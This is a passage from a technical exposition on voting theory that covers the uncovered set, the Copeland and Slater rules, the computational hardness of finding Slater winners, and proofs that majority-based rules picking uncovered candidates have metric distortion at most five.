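Covering rules out every other combination that includes a tie, because in those combinations y would do better than x against z. The rest of the construction is the same, except that a tie between two of the remaining candidates needs no extra voters. Every voter ranks x above y, so a majority-only rule that elects y from these results elects a Pareto-dominated candidate in this electorate.

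Voters who rank some candidates equally cause a different problem. Duggan considers a case where one voter prefers candidate x to candidate y and all the others are indifferent. If a win requires more than half of all voters, including the indifferent ones, x and y tie. Candidate y then belongs to all four sets, although nobody prefers it to x. Only the shallow set is sure to exclude y in such cases.

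### Copeland scores when pairs tie

The Copeland score depends on how much a tie counts, usually 0, one half or 1. *Split Cycle* defines the score as wins minus losses, which ranks candidates the same way as counting a tie as one half. Among m candidates, one with w wins and t ties has m − 1 − w − t losses, so wins minus losses equals 2(w + t/2) − (m − 1).

In the election with four voters, a beats b and ties with c, and b beats c. If a tie is worth half a point or one point, a wins. If it is worth 0, a and b share first place with one win each, even though a beats b and nobody beats a.

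Each value has a natural link with one version of the uncovered set:

- If a tie is worth 1, the winner is the candidate with the fewest losses. When y covers x in Gillies's sense, everyone who beats y also beats x, and so does y itself. Then y has fewer losses than x, so x cannot win. The winner is therefore always in Gillies's set.
- If a tie is worth 0, the winner is the candidate with the most wins. When y covers x in Bordes's sense, y beats everyone x beats, and also x. Then y has more wins, so the winner is always in Bordes's set.
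- If a tie is worth one half, or any other value from 0 to 1, the winner is in McKelvey's set. When y covers x in McKelvey's sense, y does at least as well as x against every third candidate and beats x directly, so its score is higher.

How much a tie counts can change the winners completely. In the example with six candidates, p, q and r each have one win and three ties, while s, t and u each have two wins and one tie. If ties count for nothing, s, t and u share first place, but if ties count as wins, p, q and r do. If a tie counts as half a win, all six score 2.5.

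A Copeland winner is in McKelvey's uncovered set whatever value a tie has in the Copeland score, so it reaches every rival by a weak majority path of at most two steps.

### Weak majority paths are enough for the welfare bound

Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl (2015), in *Approximating Optimal Social Choice under Metric Preferences*, proved that the Copeland rule and similar rules have distortion at most five when voters' costs are distances. Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala (2017), in *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules*, repeat the bound for the Copeland rule and other rules related to the uncovered set. In their definition, a candidate beats another if at least half the voters prefer it, with ties "broken arbitrarily", and its Copeland score is the number of such wins.

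Awarding each tied pair to one of its two candidates by this convention produces an ordinary tournament. The original two-step principle then applies, so every uncovered candidate reaches each rival in at most two wins. Some of those wins may have been ties, but at least half the voters support each step. Every candidate who is uncovered after the ties are broken was therefore in the deep set beforehand.

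Under the stricter convention, one candidate defeats another only if more than half the voters prefer the first to the second. The two-step principle can then fail if only defeats count as steps. For example, if there are only two candidates and they tie, neither has a path to the other.

The welfare bound, a factor of five, holds under every convention. Its proof requires only that at least half the voters prefer each candidate on the path to the next, so it applies to weak majority paths. The deep set consists of exactly the candidates who reach every rival by such a path in at most two steps. The bound therefore covers every candidate in any of the four sets, and every Copeland winner, whichever of the three values the Copeland score gives a tie.

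The bound also applies to W, whom every voter ranks below X. Suppose the candidates are points on a line, with W at −2, X at 0 and Y at 2. The half of the voters who rank X, W, Y are at 0, and the half who rank Y, X, W are at 1. A voter who is equally far from two candidates may rank them either way, so the distances fit the ballots. For each pair of voters, one from each half, the total distance to X is 0 + 1 = 1 and the total distance to W is 2 + 3 = 5. A rule that chooses from the deep set can therefore elect a candidate whose total distance from the voters is five times that of a rival they all prefer, without exceeding the bound.

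## Why Copeland and Slater winners are always uncovered

The Copeland and Slater rules always elect an uncovered candidate, so the welfare bound of five applies to both, even though neither rule is defined in terms of covering. Moulin states the Copeland result as a lemma, crediting Miller, and mentions the Slater result in passing in a list of open problems. We assume for now that no pairwise vote ends in a tie.

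### The two proofs

If b covers a, then b beats a and everything a beats, so b has more wins than a and a cannot be a Copeland winner.

The proof for the Slater rule works by exchanging two candidates. Suppose a ranking puts a above b although b covers a. Let a and b trade places while everyone else stays put. Candidates ranked above both or below both keep the same position relative to each. The original ranking reversed b's win over a and the new one respects it, which saves one reversal. That leaves the candidates ranked between a and b. For each such candidate z, the number of reversed results among its two contests with a and b changes as follows:

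| Results of z | Reversals before | Reversals after |
|---|---|---|
| beats a and b | 1 | 1 |
| loses to a and b | 1 | 1 |
| beats a, loses to b | 2 | 0 |

The remaining case, in which z loses to a and beats b, cannot occur because b beats everyone a beats. The exchange therefore lowers the total by at least one, so the original ranking was not a Slater ranking. Every Slater ranking thus puts each candidate above all those it covers, so no candidate covers the one at the top.

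In the four-candidate example, the ranking b, c, d, a reverses three results: a's wins over b and c, and d's win over b. Since a covers b, we swap them and get a, c, d, b, which reverses only b's win over c and d's win over a.

The proof also works with ties if we use McKelvey's version of covering, because the exchange still adds no reversal for any z and removes one on the pair itself. So Slater winners, like Copeland winners, belong to McKelvey's uncovered set.

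### Where the two rules part

Moulin credits Jean-Claude Bermond with showing, in 1972, that a tournament's Slater winners and Copeland winners can be entirely different candidates. One example is a tournament that Moulin uses for another purpose, with a bloc of five candidates, a to e, and three outsiders, x, y and z. Every member of the bloc beats x and y and loses to z. Among the outsiders, x beats y and z, and y beats z. Inside the bloc, each candidate beats those later in the alphabet.

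Candidate a has six wins, four inside the bloc and two outside. Candidate z has five, and nobody else has more than five, so a is the only Copeland winner. The Slater rule elects z, because the ranking z, a, b, c, d, e, x, y reverses only two results, the wins of x and y over z. Any ranking that puts x or y above z must reverse at least five. If x is above z, then for each bloc member g the ranking must reverse either z's win over g or g's win over x, which gives at least one reversal for each of the five members. The same argument applies to y.

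If only the results inside the bloc are rearranged, so that each member beats exactly two other members, every bloc member has four wins and z becomes the Copeland winner with five, whereas z is the Slater winner in both tournaments. Brandt and colleagues report that, under the Slater rule, rearranging the results within any bloc whose members all have the same results against outsiders cannot change which outsiders win or whether the bloc contains a winner. The Copeland rule lacks this property.

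Moulin uses the two tournaments to prove that no fixed schedule of pairwise votes always elects a Copeland winner when there are eight or more candidates. In any such schedule, a bloc member wins in both tournaments or in neither, but the Copeland rule elects a in one and z in the other.

With ties, the two rules can disagree in an even simpler setting. *The Computational Complexity of Choice Sets*, by Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein, gives an example with five candidates, in which a beats b, b beats the other three, and all remaining pairs tie. Ranking a first, b second and the others below reverses no majority win, so a is the Slater winner. The Copeland score, wins minus losses, is two for b and one for a, so b is the Copeland winner despite losing to a.

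### A Copeland winner that loses to every other uncovered candidate

An uncovered candidate can still do poorly against the other uncovered candidates. Moulin's main example has 13 candidates: four strong ones, called a, b, c and d, and nine weak ones in three trios. The members of the trios are called β, γ and δ, and each trio is a three-way cycle.

| Candidate | Beats | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| a | all nine weak candidates | 9 |
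| b | a, c, every γ, every δ | 8 |
| c | a, d, every β, every δ | 8 |
| d | a, b, every β, every γ | 8 |
| each β | b, every γ, one other β | 5 |
| each γ | c, every δ, one other γ | 5 |
| each δ | d, every β, one other δ | 5 |

Candidate d covers each β, b covers each γ, and c covers each δ, so the uncovered set is {a, b, c, d}. Candidate a is the only Copeland winner, although it loses to b, c and d. It is uncovered because of the weak candidates, since it beats a β that beats b, a γ that beats c, and a δ that beats d.

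The Slater rule does not elect a here, because the best ranking with a on top reverses 22 of the 78 results, while the ranking c, d, a, then the βs, b, the γs and the δs reverses 20. Slater winners are always uncovered, so at least one of b, c and d must win. The tournament treats these three symmetrically, so all of them are Slater winners.

Moulin's Theorem 2 shows how many candidates such an example needs. Let the inner cycle be the top cycle of the tournament restricted to its uncovered candidates; in the example, it consists of b, c and d. Every Copeland winner belongs to the inner cycle when there are at most nine candidates, and at least one does when there are at most twelve.

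The proof is clearest when the inner cycle has three members. Suppose a Copeland winner a lies outside it. Then all three members beat a. Let p be the number of candidates other than these four, so a has at most p wins, and no member of the cycle can have more wins than a. Each member already has two wins, one over a and one over another member, so it can beat at most p − 2 of the p others and must lose to at least two of them. Together, the three members lose at least six times to these p candidates. With nine candidates in total, p is five, so some outsider x beats two members of the inner cycle.

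An alternative x outside a three-member inner cycle cannot beat two of its members. If x were uncovered, beating even one member would put x in the cycle. So some uncovered y covers x and therefore beats the same two members. This puts y in the cycle, which is a contradiction because each member of a three-member cycle beats only one other. Moulin treats larger inner cycles separately.

If no Copeland winner is in the inner cycle, the cycle's members must have fewer wins than a, so each loses to at least three outsiders. For these losses to be to different outsiders, p must be at least nine, which takes 13 candidates. Moulin's tournament has exactly this structure. He also gives a ten-candidate version in which each trio is replaced by a pair. There a, b, c and d all have six wins, so a shares the Copeland win with the three candidates that beat it.

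How serious this is depends on how much a win over a weak candidate should count. Candidate a loses three contests, one fewer than each of b, c and d. But its lead comes entirely from beating covered candidates, and anyone who thinks covered candidates should not win may doubt that beating them should decide the election. Moulin took the example as a reason to prefer another method, the Banks set. The welfare bound applies equally to all four candidates.

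### The work of finding a winner

Counting wins requires checking each pairwise result once. With a hundred candidates there are 4,950 results, and a computer finds the Copeland winner immediately.

Applying the Slater rule means finding a best ranking, and the number of rankings grows too fast to try them all, from about six billion for 13 candidates to more than two billion billion for 20. Moulin asked in 1986 whether a Slater winner could be computed easily. Two decades later, Noga Alon, Vincent Conitzer, and the team of Pierre Charbit, Stéphan Thomassé and Anders Yeo independently answered him by proving that finding the fewest reversals that remove all cycles from a tournament is NP-hard.

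Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check fast. "Can 20 reversals remove every cycle?" is one of them, since the evidence is a ranking that reverses only 20 results. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every question in NP, including thousands of scheduling, routing and design problems. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

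The proofs show that tournaments can encode other hard problems. *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP* (Lampis, 2021) adapts a construction from Conitzer that turns a logical formula into a tournament. The tournament has six large blocs of candidates for each variable, and the order of three of them in a good ranking represents "true" or "false". It also has a small bloc for each clause, which a ranking can place with fewer reversals if the chosen values satisfy that clause. We can then tell from the best ranking whether some choice of values satisfies the whole formula.

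Finding one Slater winner is no easier than finding a full Slater ranking. If we had a fast method for finding a winner, we could rank that candidate first, remove it, and repeat with the remaining candidates until all were ranked.

Even verifying a Slater winner is hard, because a ranking with c on top gives an upper bound on the number of reversals c needs but doesn't show that every other ranking needs at least as many. Lampis proved that deciding whether a given candidate is a Slater winner is complete for the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with a single batch of NP questions, all answered together. Here the questions would be, for every number k, whether k reversals are enough to remove all cycles, and whether they are enough with c on top. The result holds even for elections with seven voters, so having few voters doesn't make the problem easy when there are many options.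 Deciding whether a candidate wins under Kemeny's rule is equally hard.

NP-hardness concerns how the work grows in the worst cases, so the Slater rule is still practical in small elections. With 20 candidates, a program can find the fewest reversals for every subset of candidates, building each answer from those for smaller subsets. That means about a million subsets, which a computer handles easily, but with 100 candidates there are more than 10^30, which is far too many for this method.

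Slater rankings can also be approximated. Brandt and colleagues cite a 2007 result by Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy, whose method comes within any chosen percentage of the fewest reversals and is fast for each fixed percentage. The top candidate in an approximate ranking might be covered, but the exchange from the proof fixes this by swapping any candidate with a lower-ranked one that covers it. Each swap removes at least one reversal, so the process ends after at most as many swaps as there are pairs of candidates, and no candidate then covers the one on top. If only an uncovered winner is needed, counting each candidate's wins is enough.

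### Other methods that stay inside

Three other methods always choose from the uncovered set of a tournament:

| Method | Chooses |
|---|---|
| Banks set | the top candidate of every cycle-free group that no outsider beats in full |
| Minimal covering set | the smallest set in which, whenever one outsider joins, some member covers it |
| Bipartisan set | the candidates with a positive chance in the one lottery that no rival beats on average |

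A Banks winner a is the top of a transitively ordered group of alternatives, chosen so that no alternative beats every member of the group. If b covered a, then b would beat a and everything a beats. It would therefore beat the whole group, which contradicts the definition, so Banks winners are always uncovered.

The bipartisan set comes from a game in which two parties each pick a candidate and the majority decides between them. The party whose candidate wins gains one point and the other loses one. A tournament has exactly one lottery over candidates against which no choice has a positive expected score, and the bipartisan set contains the candidates with a positive chance in that lottery. Each of them has an expected score of exactly zero against it. If b covers a, then b scores at least as well as a against every candidate, and strictly better against a itself. So if a were in the bipartisan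 set, b would have a positive expected score against the lottery, which is impossible.

The bipartisan set always lies inside the minimal covering set, and both are fast to compute. One member of the Banks set is also easy to find by going through the candidates in any order and adding each one to a list if it beats everyone already there. The last candidate added is a member. Brandt and colleagues report that deciding whether a given candidate belongs to the Banks set is NP-hard, even with five voters.

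These methods can disagree completely. In Moulin's tournament, the Banks set is b, c and d, so it excludes the Copeland winner. Olivier Hudry proved in 1999 that this can happen only with 13 or more candidates. The Banks and Slater winners can be entirely different with 14 candidates. *The Banks Set and the Bipartisan Set May Be Disjoint* (Brandt and Grundbacher, 2023) settled the last open case with a tournament whose 36 candidates split exactly into the two sets. The nine members of the bipartisan set have 19 wins each, and the 27 members of the Banks set have 17, which is below the average of 17.5. The Banks set can therefore consist entirely of candidates with worse than average records, which weighs against Moulin's argument for preferring it to the Copeland rule.

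### Well-known rules that can leave the uncovered set

When a Condorcet winner exists, it is the only uncovered candidate, so a rule that elects anyone else elects a covered candidate. C is the Condorcet winner in the 21-voter election, but counting first places elects A. Borda's method elects B, as does instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places.

Some rules that respect Condorcet winners can leave it too. Three of the best known use the margins of the pairwise votes:

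- Kemeny's rule picks the ranking for which the margins of the reversed results add up to the least, and elects its top candidate. The Slater rule is the special case in which all margins count equally.
- Ranked Pairs goes through the results from the largest margin to the smallest and keeps each one unless it would complete a cycle with those it has already kept.
- Schulze's rule measures a chain of wins by its narrowest margin. A candidate wins if, for every rival, its strongest chain to that rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back.

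Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein note that all three always choose from sets that coincide with the top cycle when there are no ties. An election with nine voters shows that they do not always choose from the uncovered set:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | b, a, c, d |
| 2 | c, d, a, b |
| 2 | d, a, b, c |
| 1 | a, b, c, d |
| 1 | b, c, d, a |
| 1 | c, d, b, a |

Here c beats d by 7 votes to 2, while b beats c and d beats a, each by 6 to 3. The other three results are 5 to 4, with a beating both b and c, and d beating b. Every pair has the same winner as in the four-candidate example, so a covers b.

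All three rules elect b. The ranking b, c, d, a reverses only the three results decided by one vote, for a total margin of three, and any other ranking reverses a total margin of at least four. Ranked Pairs keeps c over d, b over c and d over a, which produces the same ranking. Under Schulze's rule, b reaches every rival by a chain of wins whose narrowest margin is three, while every chain to b ends in a win by one vote. The rule in *Split Cycle* also elects b, as does minimax, which picks the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. Minimax can elect a candidate outside the top cycle.

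The case for b is strong in this election. Although a beats every candidate that b beats, b gets more votes than a against both c and d. Against c, b gets six votes and a gets five; against d, b gets four and a gets three. But Fishburn's three ballots produce the same majority arrows, so a rule that uses only those arrows and elects b here must also elect b there, where every voter prefers a to b. A rule that uses margins can choose differently in the two elections.

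A rule that elects a candidate outside the uncovered set loses the two-step path, so any welfare guarantee for it has to come from the margins of victory. Restricting these rules to the uncovered candidates restores the path. But with b removed, a, c and d form a cycle whose narrowest result is a's win over c, so Kemeny, Ranked Pairs and Schulze all elect c, even though six of the nine voters prefer b to c.

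## How the two-step principle limits welfare loss to a factor of five

An uncovered winner either beats a given rival by majority or beats another candidate who beats that rival. This holds for every rival, including the candidate with the lowest total cost to voters. It limits the welfare loss only under some assumption about costs, because otherwise a majority with only a slight preference could impose an unlimited loss on the minority. The usual assumption is that costs behave like distances.

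### Costs as distances

Voters and candidates can be modeled as points in a space, where each voter's cost for a candidate is the distance between the two. If a town is choosing a site for a library, the space is a map. In an election, it might have one dimension for each political issue. Each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest. Researchers call such preferences metric because they are based on distance. The people who count the ballots do not know the distances or what the space looks like.

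We write d(a, b) for the distance between points a and b. Distances are never negative, are the same in both directions, and obey the triangle inequality d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c), so going from a to c through b is never shorter than going directly. Two different points can be at distance zero, so a voter can agree with a candidate completely.

The proofs rely on two consequences. Let w be the distance between candidates W and X.

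- No voter's costs for W and X differ by more than w.
- Every voter's costs for W and X add up to at least w.

These facts link one voter's distances from the candidates to another's. If some voters are much closer to one of W and X than to the other, the two candidates must be far apart. Any voter who is almost equally far from W and X must then be far from both.

In the election with 21 voters, eleven prefer C to B and ten prefer B to C. Suppose that only these two candidates stand, and put them ten units apart on a line, with B at 0 and C at 10. Here are two of the many ways to place the voters:

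| | The eleven who prefer C | The ten who prefer B | Total distance to B | Total distance to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First placement | at 5 | at 0 | 55 | 155 |
| Second placement | at 10 | at 5 | 160 | 50 |

Voters at 5 are equally far from both candidates, so both placements fit the ballots. In the first, the eleven are indifferent and the ten strongly prefer B, so B is a much better choice. In the second, the roles are reversed.

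### Social cost and distortion

A candidate's social cost is the sum of its distances to all the voters. In the first placement, B's social cost is 55 and C's is 155. A set of distances fits the ballots if no voter ranks a candidate above a nearer one.

For given ballots, a winner's distortion is the highest ratio of its social cost to the lowest social cost of any candidate, over all distances consistent with those ballots. A voting rule's distortion is the highest distortion of its winners over all possible ballots, with any number of voters and candidates. In some cases the ratio approaches this highest value without reaching it. If the lowest social cost is zero, the ratio counts as 1 when the winner's social cost is also zero, and as infinite otherwise.

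The first placement shows that electing C has a distortion of at least 155/55, or about 2.82. The second shows that electing B has a distortion of at least 160/50, or 3.2. If the voters were evenly split, both figures would be 3. Anshelevich and colleagues use the even split to prove that no rule that picks a single winner from the rankings without using chance can guarantee a distortion below 3, because whichever candidate wins, half the voters may be at the loser's position and the other half midway between the two.

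Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006), in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*, defined distortion for voters who assign each candidate a numerical utility that need not behave like a distance. Nine years later, Anshelevich and colleagues used distances instead and found that this greatly reduces the distortion of many rules.

### How much the assumption rules out

Assuming metric preferences does not restrict how voters can rank the candidates, so every kind of majority cycle remains possible. Distances between 1 and 2 always satisfy the triangle inequality, because any two of them add up to at least 2 and none exceeds 2. We can therefore produce any set of rankings by letting each voter's distances rise from 1 for the first choice to 2 for the last.

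We can also infer little from the ballots about which candidate is best. For any candidate X, the ballots are consistent with each voter being at distance 1 from X and from everyone that voter ranks above X, and at distance 2 from everyone below. With these distances, X has a lower social cost than every rival, unless some rival is above X on every ballot. As Anshelevich and colleagues point out, we can be sure who is best only if one candidate is everybody's first choice.

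The assumption does strictly limit how strongly voters can feel relative to one another. If a single voter would be perfectly happy with either W or X, that voter's distance to each is zero, so W and X are at the same point and every other voter must be indifferent between them. Real electorates do not fit this pattern. In *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier*, Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2023) accept that spatial models cannot capture most real situations perfectly, but they cite evidence that such models can be more accurate than other models of preferences. Adding up costs also assumes that we can compare one person's cost with another's, which Anshelevich and colleagues concede is unnatural for some decisions.

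### One majority win gives a factor of three

Suppose a share p > 0 of the voters prefer W to X. Each of these voters is at least as far from X as from W, and their distances to the two add up to at least w, so each is at least w/2 from X. The average distance from all voters to X is therefore at least pw/2.

Now consider how much more W costs each voter than X does. For those who prefer W, the extra cost is zero or less. For the others, it is at most w. The average extra cost is therefore at most (1 − p)w. Dividing this by pw/2 gives the bound:

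social cost of W ≤ (1 + 2(1 − p)/p) × social cost of X

The factor simplifies to 2/p − 1. It is 1 if everyone prefers W, 2 if two thirds do, 3 if half do, and 5 if only a third do. As p approaches zero, it grows without limit.

For B and C, the share preferring C is 11/21, so the factor is 31/11, or about 2.82. The first placement reaches this ratio, so it is the worst case for C among all distances that fit the ballots. Similarly, the worst case for B is 3.2.

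A Condorcet winner has more than half the votes against every rival, so its distortion is below 3. In the full election with 21 voters, C's narrowest win is over B, so C's social cost is at most 2.82 times that of any other candidate. Counting first places elects A, but only eight voters prefer A to each rival, so the bound for A is 4.25.

### Two majority wins give a factor of five

Suppose W weakly beats Y and Y weakly beats X, meaning that at least half the voters prefer the first candidate in each pair to the second. By the one-step bound, W's social cost is at most three times Y's, and Y's is at most three times X's, so W's is at most nine times X's.

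This is too pessimistic because the two worst cases cannot occur together. When exactly half the voters prefer W to Y, W's total distance from the voters is three times Y's only if the other half are all at Y. Y's total distance is three times X's only if half the voters are at X and the rest are midway between X and Y, which leaves nobody at Y.

For a better bound, we have to consider both votes together. Let w be the distance from W to X, and y the distance from Y to X. We can assume that the number of voters is even, because counting every voter twice doubles all the social costs and leaves their ratios unchanged. Let S be a set of exactly half the voters, all of whom prefer W to Y, and let T be a set of exactly half the voters, all of whom prefer Y to X. S and T may overlap.

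For each voter v, we need to know how much farther v can be from W than from X, and how close v can be to X.

- If v is in both groups, then v is at least as close to W as to Y, and at least as close to Y as to X. So W costs v no more than X does, and v is at least w/2 from X.
- If v is in S only, then d(v, W) ≤ d(v, Y) ≤ d(v, X) + y, so the extra cost is at most y. Also, w ≤ d(v, W) + d(v, X) ≤ 2d(v, X) + y, so v is at least (w − y)/2 from X.
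- If v is in T only, then v is at least y/2 from X, by the same reasoning as in the one-step bound. The extra cost is at most w.
- If v is in neither group, the extra cost is still at most w, but v may be at X.

If s is the share of voters in both groups, the shares in the other three follow, because each group contains half the voters:

| Voter belongs to | Share of voters | Extra cost of W over X, at most | Distance to X, at least |
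|---|---|---|---|
| S and T | s | 0 | w/2 |
| S only | ½ − s | y | (w − y)/2 |
| T only | ½ − s | w | y/2 |
| neither | s | w | 0 |

First suppose that w is at least y. The average distance from the voters to X is then at least

s × w/2 + (½ − s) × (w − y)/2 + (½ − s) × y/2 = w/4.

Both y and s cancel out in the sum. Since no voter's extra cost exceeds w, the average extra cost is at most four times the average distance to X. The social cost of W is therefore at most five times that of X.

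Now suppose w is less than y. Then (w − y)/2 is negative and gives no useful bound, but the voters in T, who make up half of all voters, are each at least y/2 from X. The average distance to X is therefore at least y/4, which is more than w/4. The average extra distance is again at most w, so the factor is below five.

Anshelevich and colleagues split their proof into the same two cases. Munagala and Wang's *Improved Metric Distortion for Deterministic Social Choice Rules* (2019) writes out both cases in full for majorities of other sizes, and its argument reduces to this one when both shares are one half. The proof doesn't assume that X is the best candidate, so the bound holds against any rival that W can reach in two steps.

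### When the loss comes close to five

The proof made little use of the column of extra costs, which shows when the loss can be large. If w is at least y, the average extra cost is at most (½ − s)y + w/2, and the factor is at most

3 + 2(1 − 2s) × y/w.

If w is less than y, it is at most 1 + 4(1 − s) × w/y. Both expressions reach five only when y equals w and s is zero. In the worst case, therefore, Y is as far from X as W is, and the two majorities have no voter in common.

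The earlier example with W at −2, X at 0 and Y at 2 meets both conditions. The voters at 0 form S and those at 1 form T. Each voter is as close to X as the table allows and has the greatest possible extra distance to W. The voters' total distance to W is five times their total distance to X.

If the number of voters n is odd, any two majorities share at least one voter. So s is at least 1/n, and the factor is at most 5 − 4/n. This bound is about 4.81 for 21 voters and approaches five as n grows.

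If more than a third of the voters prefer W to X, the one-step bound gives a factor below five, even if W loses the direct vote between them. The two-step path improves on that bound only when X beats W by more than two to one, as in the example on the line, where every voter prefers X to W.

The limits in the table are special cases of two general ones. If a voter ranks candidate i above candidate j, then i costs that voter at most d(j, X) more than X does, and the voter's distance to X is at least half of d(i, X) − d(j, X). Charikar and colleagues study biased metrics, which are sets of distances that place every voter as close to X as these limits allow and make every other candidate's extra cost as high as they allow. Refining earlier work by two of them, they show that for any distances that fit the ballots, some biased metric gives at least as much distortion. Checking biased metrics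 is therefore enough to bound a rule's distortion.

Charikar and colleagues apply this method to the uncovered set and derive the bound of five from two inequalities. If w is at least y, the average extra cost is at most (w + y)/2 and the average distance to X is at least w/4. If w is less than y, the average extra cost is at most y and the average distance to X is at least y/4. In both cases the extra cost is at most four times the distance to X, so the total cost is at most five times that distance.

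### The rules that inherit the bound

A rule that always chooses from the uncovered set elects a winner W that is the best candidate X or beats X, at least weakly, in one or two steps. If W is X, no welfare is lost. If W weakly beats X, the loss is at most a factor of three. Otherwise, W weakly beats some Y who weakly beats X, and the loss is at most a factor of five. The rule's distortion is therefore at most five, for any number of voters and candidates and any metric space.

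The Copeland and Slater rules both meet this condition. Anshelevich and colleagues state their theorem for the Copeland rule but note that the proof works for any member of the uncovered set, so the bound also holds for the Banks set, the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set.

All these rules share the same guarantee, so it gives no reason to prefer one to another. Finding a Slater winner takes extra work but does not improve the bound, and no majority-only rule can guarantee a distortion below five. Anshelevich and colleagues obtain the same figure for the Copeland rule when they measure welfare by the median voter's cost instead of the total.

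### Paths of any length

We could try to extend the table to longer paths, but each extra step doubles the number of groups. Frank and Lederer (2024), in *The Metric Distortion of Randomized Social Choice Functions*, use a simpler argument that handles one step at a time. They show that if P weakly beats Q, then for any candidate X:

social cost of P ≤ social cost of Q + 2 × social cost of X

The voters who prefer P to Q are at least as numerous as those who prefer Q to P. We can therefore pair each voter v who prefers Q with a different voter v′ who prefers P. The triangle inequality allows us to travel from v to P by way of X and v′:

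d(v, P) ≤ d(v, X) + d(X, v′) + d(v′, P)

Since v′ prefers P to Q, we can replace d(v′, P) with d(v′, Q), which is at least as large. From v′ we can reach Q by going back through X and v:

d(v′, Q) ≤ d(v′, X) + d(X, v) + d(v, Q)

Combining the two gives

d(v, P) ≤ d(v, Q) + 2d(v, X) + 2d(v′, X).

So the distance from v to P is at most the distance from v to Q plus twice the sum of the distances from v and v′ to X. Every voter who prefers P to Q is at least as close to P as to Q. Each voter appears in at most one pair, so when we sum over all voters, the extra terms total at most twice the social cost of X.

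If a path of k steps leads from the winner W to X, with at least half the voters supporting each step, then the social cost of W is at most 1 + 2k times that of X, because each step back from X towards W adds at most twice the social cost of X. This gives a bound of three for one step, five for two and seven for three, whereas multiplying the one-step bounds would give 3, 9 and 27. The 1 + 2k bound grows more slowly because we compare each step's extra cost with the social cost of X, not with that of the next candidate on the path.

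Frank and Lederer state the result as Proposition 1. They define the majority distance from one candidate to another as the length of the shortest weak majority path between them, or infinity if none exists. For a rule that elects a single candidate, the winner's distortion is at most one plus twice its greatest majority distance to any rival. They note that the bound of five for the uncovered set follows directly.

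### The same bound from a flow

Kempe (2019), in *An Analysis Framework for Metric Voting based on LP Duality*, reaches the same figure by a different method, which also shows which voters are responsible for the loss. He starts by treating the search for the worst distances for given ballots as a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. The unknowns are the distances between voters and candidates. The constraints require these distances to satisfy a form of the triangle inequality and fit the ballots. They also require the social cost of X to be 1 and every other candidate's to be at least 1. The program then maximises the social cost of W.

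Every linear program of this kind has a counterpart, called its dual, in which one minimises instead. Any solution of the dual, even a poor one, gives an upper limit on the original maximum. Kempe shows that one can find solutions of the dual by moving units of flow between voters and candidates. Each voter begins with one unit at W, and all the units must end up at X. There are two kinds of move:

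- A voter can move units from one candidate to another whom that voter ranks lower. This is free, because the second candidate is at least as far away as the first.
- A voter can pass units to another voter at the same candidate. Each unit passed adds 1 to the charge of both voters, because for voters v and v′ and a candidate Y, d(v, Y) is at most d(v′, Y) + d(v, X) + d(v′, X).

Each voter's total charge is the sum of these charges plus the number of units the voter brings to X. The social cost of W is at most the social cost of X times the highest total charge of any voter.

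For a path of two steps, we can use the same groups S and T as before. The voters outside S pass their units to voters in S, so every voter has a charge of 1. Each voter in S now has two units and moves them from W to Y. The voters in S only then pass both of their units to voters in T only, which adds 2 to the charge of each. Finally, every voter in T moves two units from Y to X, which adds another 2. The totals are:

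| Voter belongs to | Passing at W | Passing at Y | Arriving at X | Total charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S and T | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| S only | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| T only | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| neither | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The highest total charge is five, which proves the bound again without separate cases for w and y. We can also get a finer limit on the social cost of W by multiplying each voter's distance to X by that voter's own charge and adding up the results. The loss therefore comes close to five only if nearly all of the social cost of X comes from voters in T alone. When each majority is exactly half the electorate, these voters prefer Y to both W and X.

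Kempe also bounds the social cost for longer chains. If at least half the voters prefer each candidate in a chain of ℓ candidates to the next, the first candidate's social cost is at most 2ℓ − 1 times the last's. The chain has k = ℓ − 1 steps, so this bound equals 1 + 2k. Kempe proves versions for chains in which the share of voters supporting each step is larger or smaller than half.

### What the top cycle guarantees

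With m candidates, the shortest chain of majority wins from a member of the top cycle to a rival has at most m − 1 steps, since it repeats no candidate. A winner from the top cycle therefore has a distortion of at most 1 + 2(m − 1) = 2m − 1. Unlike the bound for the uncovered set, this bound grows with the number of candidates.

Some tournaments require chains of this length. In one example, the candidates are numbered from 1 to m, and each beats the next candidate and everyone at least two places before it. Candidate 1 then beats only candidate 2, and a chain can move forward only one place at a time, so candidate 1 needs m − 1 steps to reach candidate m. All the candidates are in the top cycle, because this chain passes through every candidate and candidate m beats candidate 1. With four candidates, ordered b, c, d, a, this is the tournament from Fishburn's example. The covered candidate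 b needs three steps to reach a, and its bound is seven. With a hundred candidates, the bound for candidate 1 is 199.

Frank and Lederer show that no better bound is possible for a majority-only rule that elects such a candidate. Choosing an arbitrary member of the top cycle therefore has no better welfare guarantee than counting first places. With m candidates, the one with the most first places is the favourite of at least one voter in m, so at least that share prefers it to any given rival, and the one-step bound gives 2m − 1. Anshelevich and colleagues prove that counting first places and Borda's method both have a distortion of exactly 2m − 1.

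Paths can be short even when the top cycle is large. In Moulin's example, candidates are numbered and each beats everyone with a higher number, except that the last beats the first. Any candidate can reach any other in at most three steps. With 100 candidates, candidate 99 wins only one contest, but its distortion is therefore still at most seven. Candidate 100 also wins only one, but it beats candidate 1, who beats everyone else, so it is uncovered and its bound is five.

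A majority-only rule that elects someone outside the top cycle has no welfare guarantee. Frank and Lederer show that the same majority relation can come from an electorate in which every voter ranks all members of the top cycle above everyone else. All the voters and top-cycle members can then be at a single point, with the winner elsewhere. The winner has a positive social cost and the best candidate has none, so the distortion is infinite.

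## Why no rule that sees only majority results can guarantee less than five

A rule that always elects an uncovered candidate has a distortion of at most five. No majority-only rule can guarantee less unless it uses chance. The proof uses only three candidates in a majority cycle.

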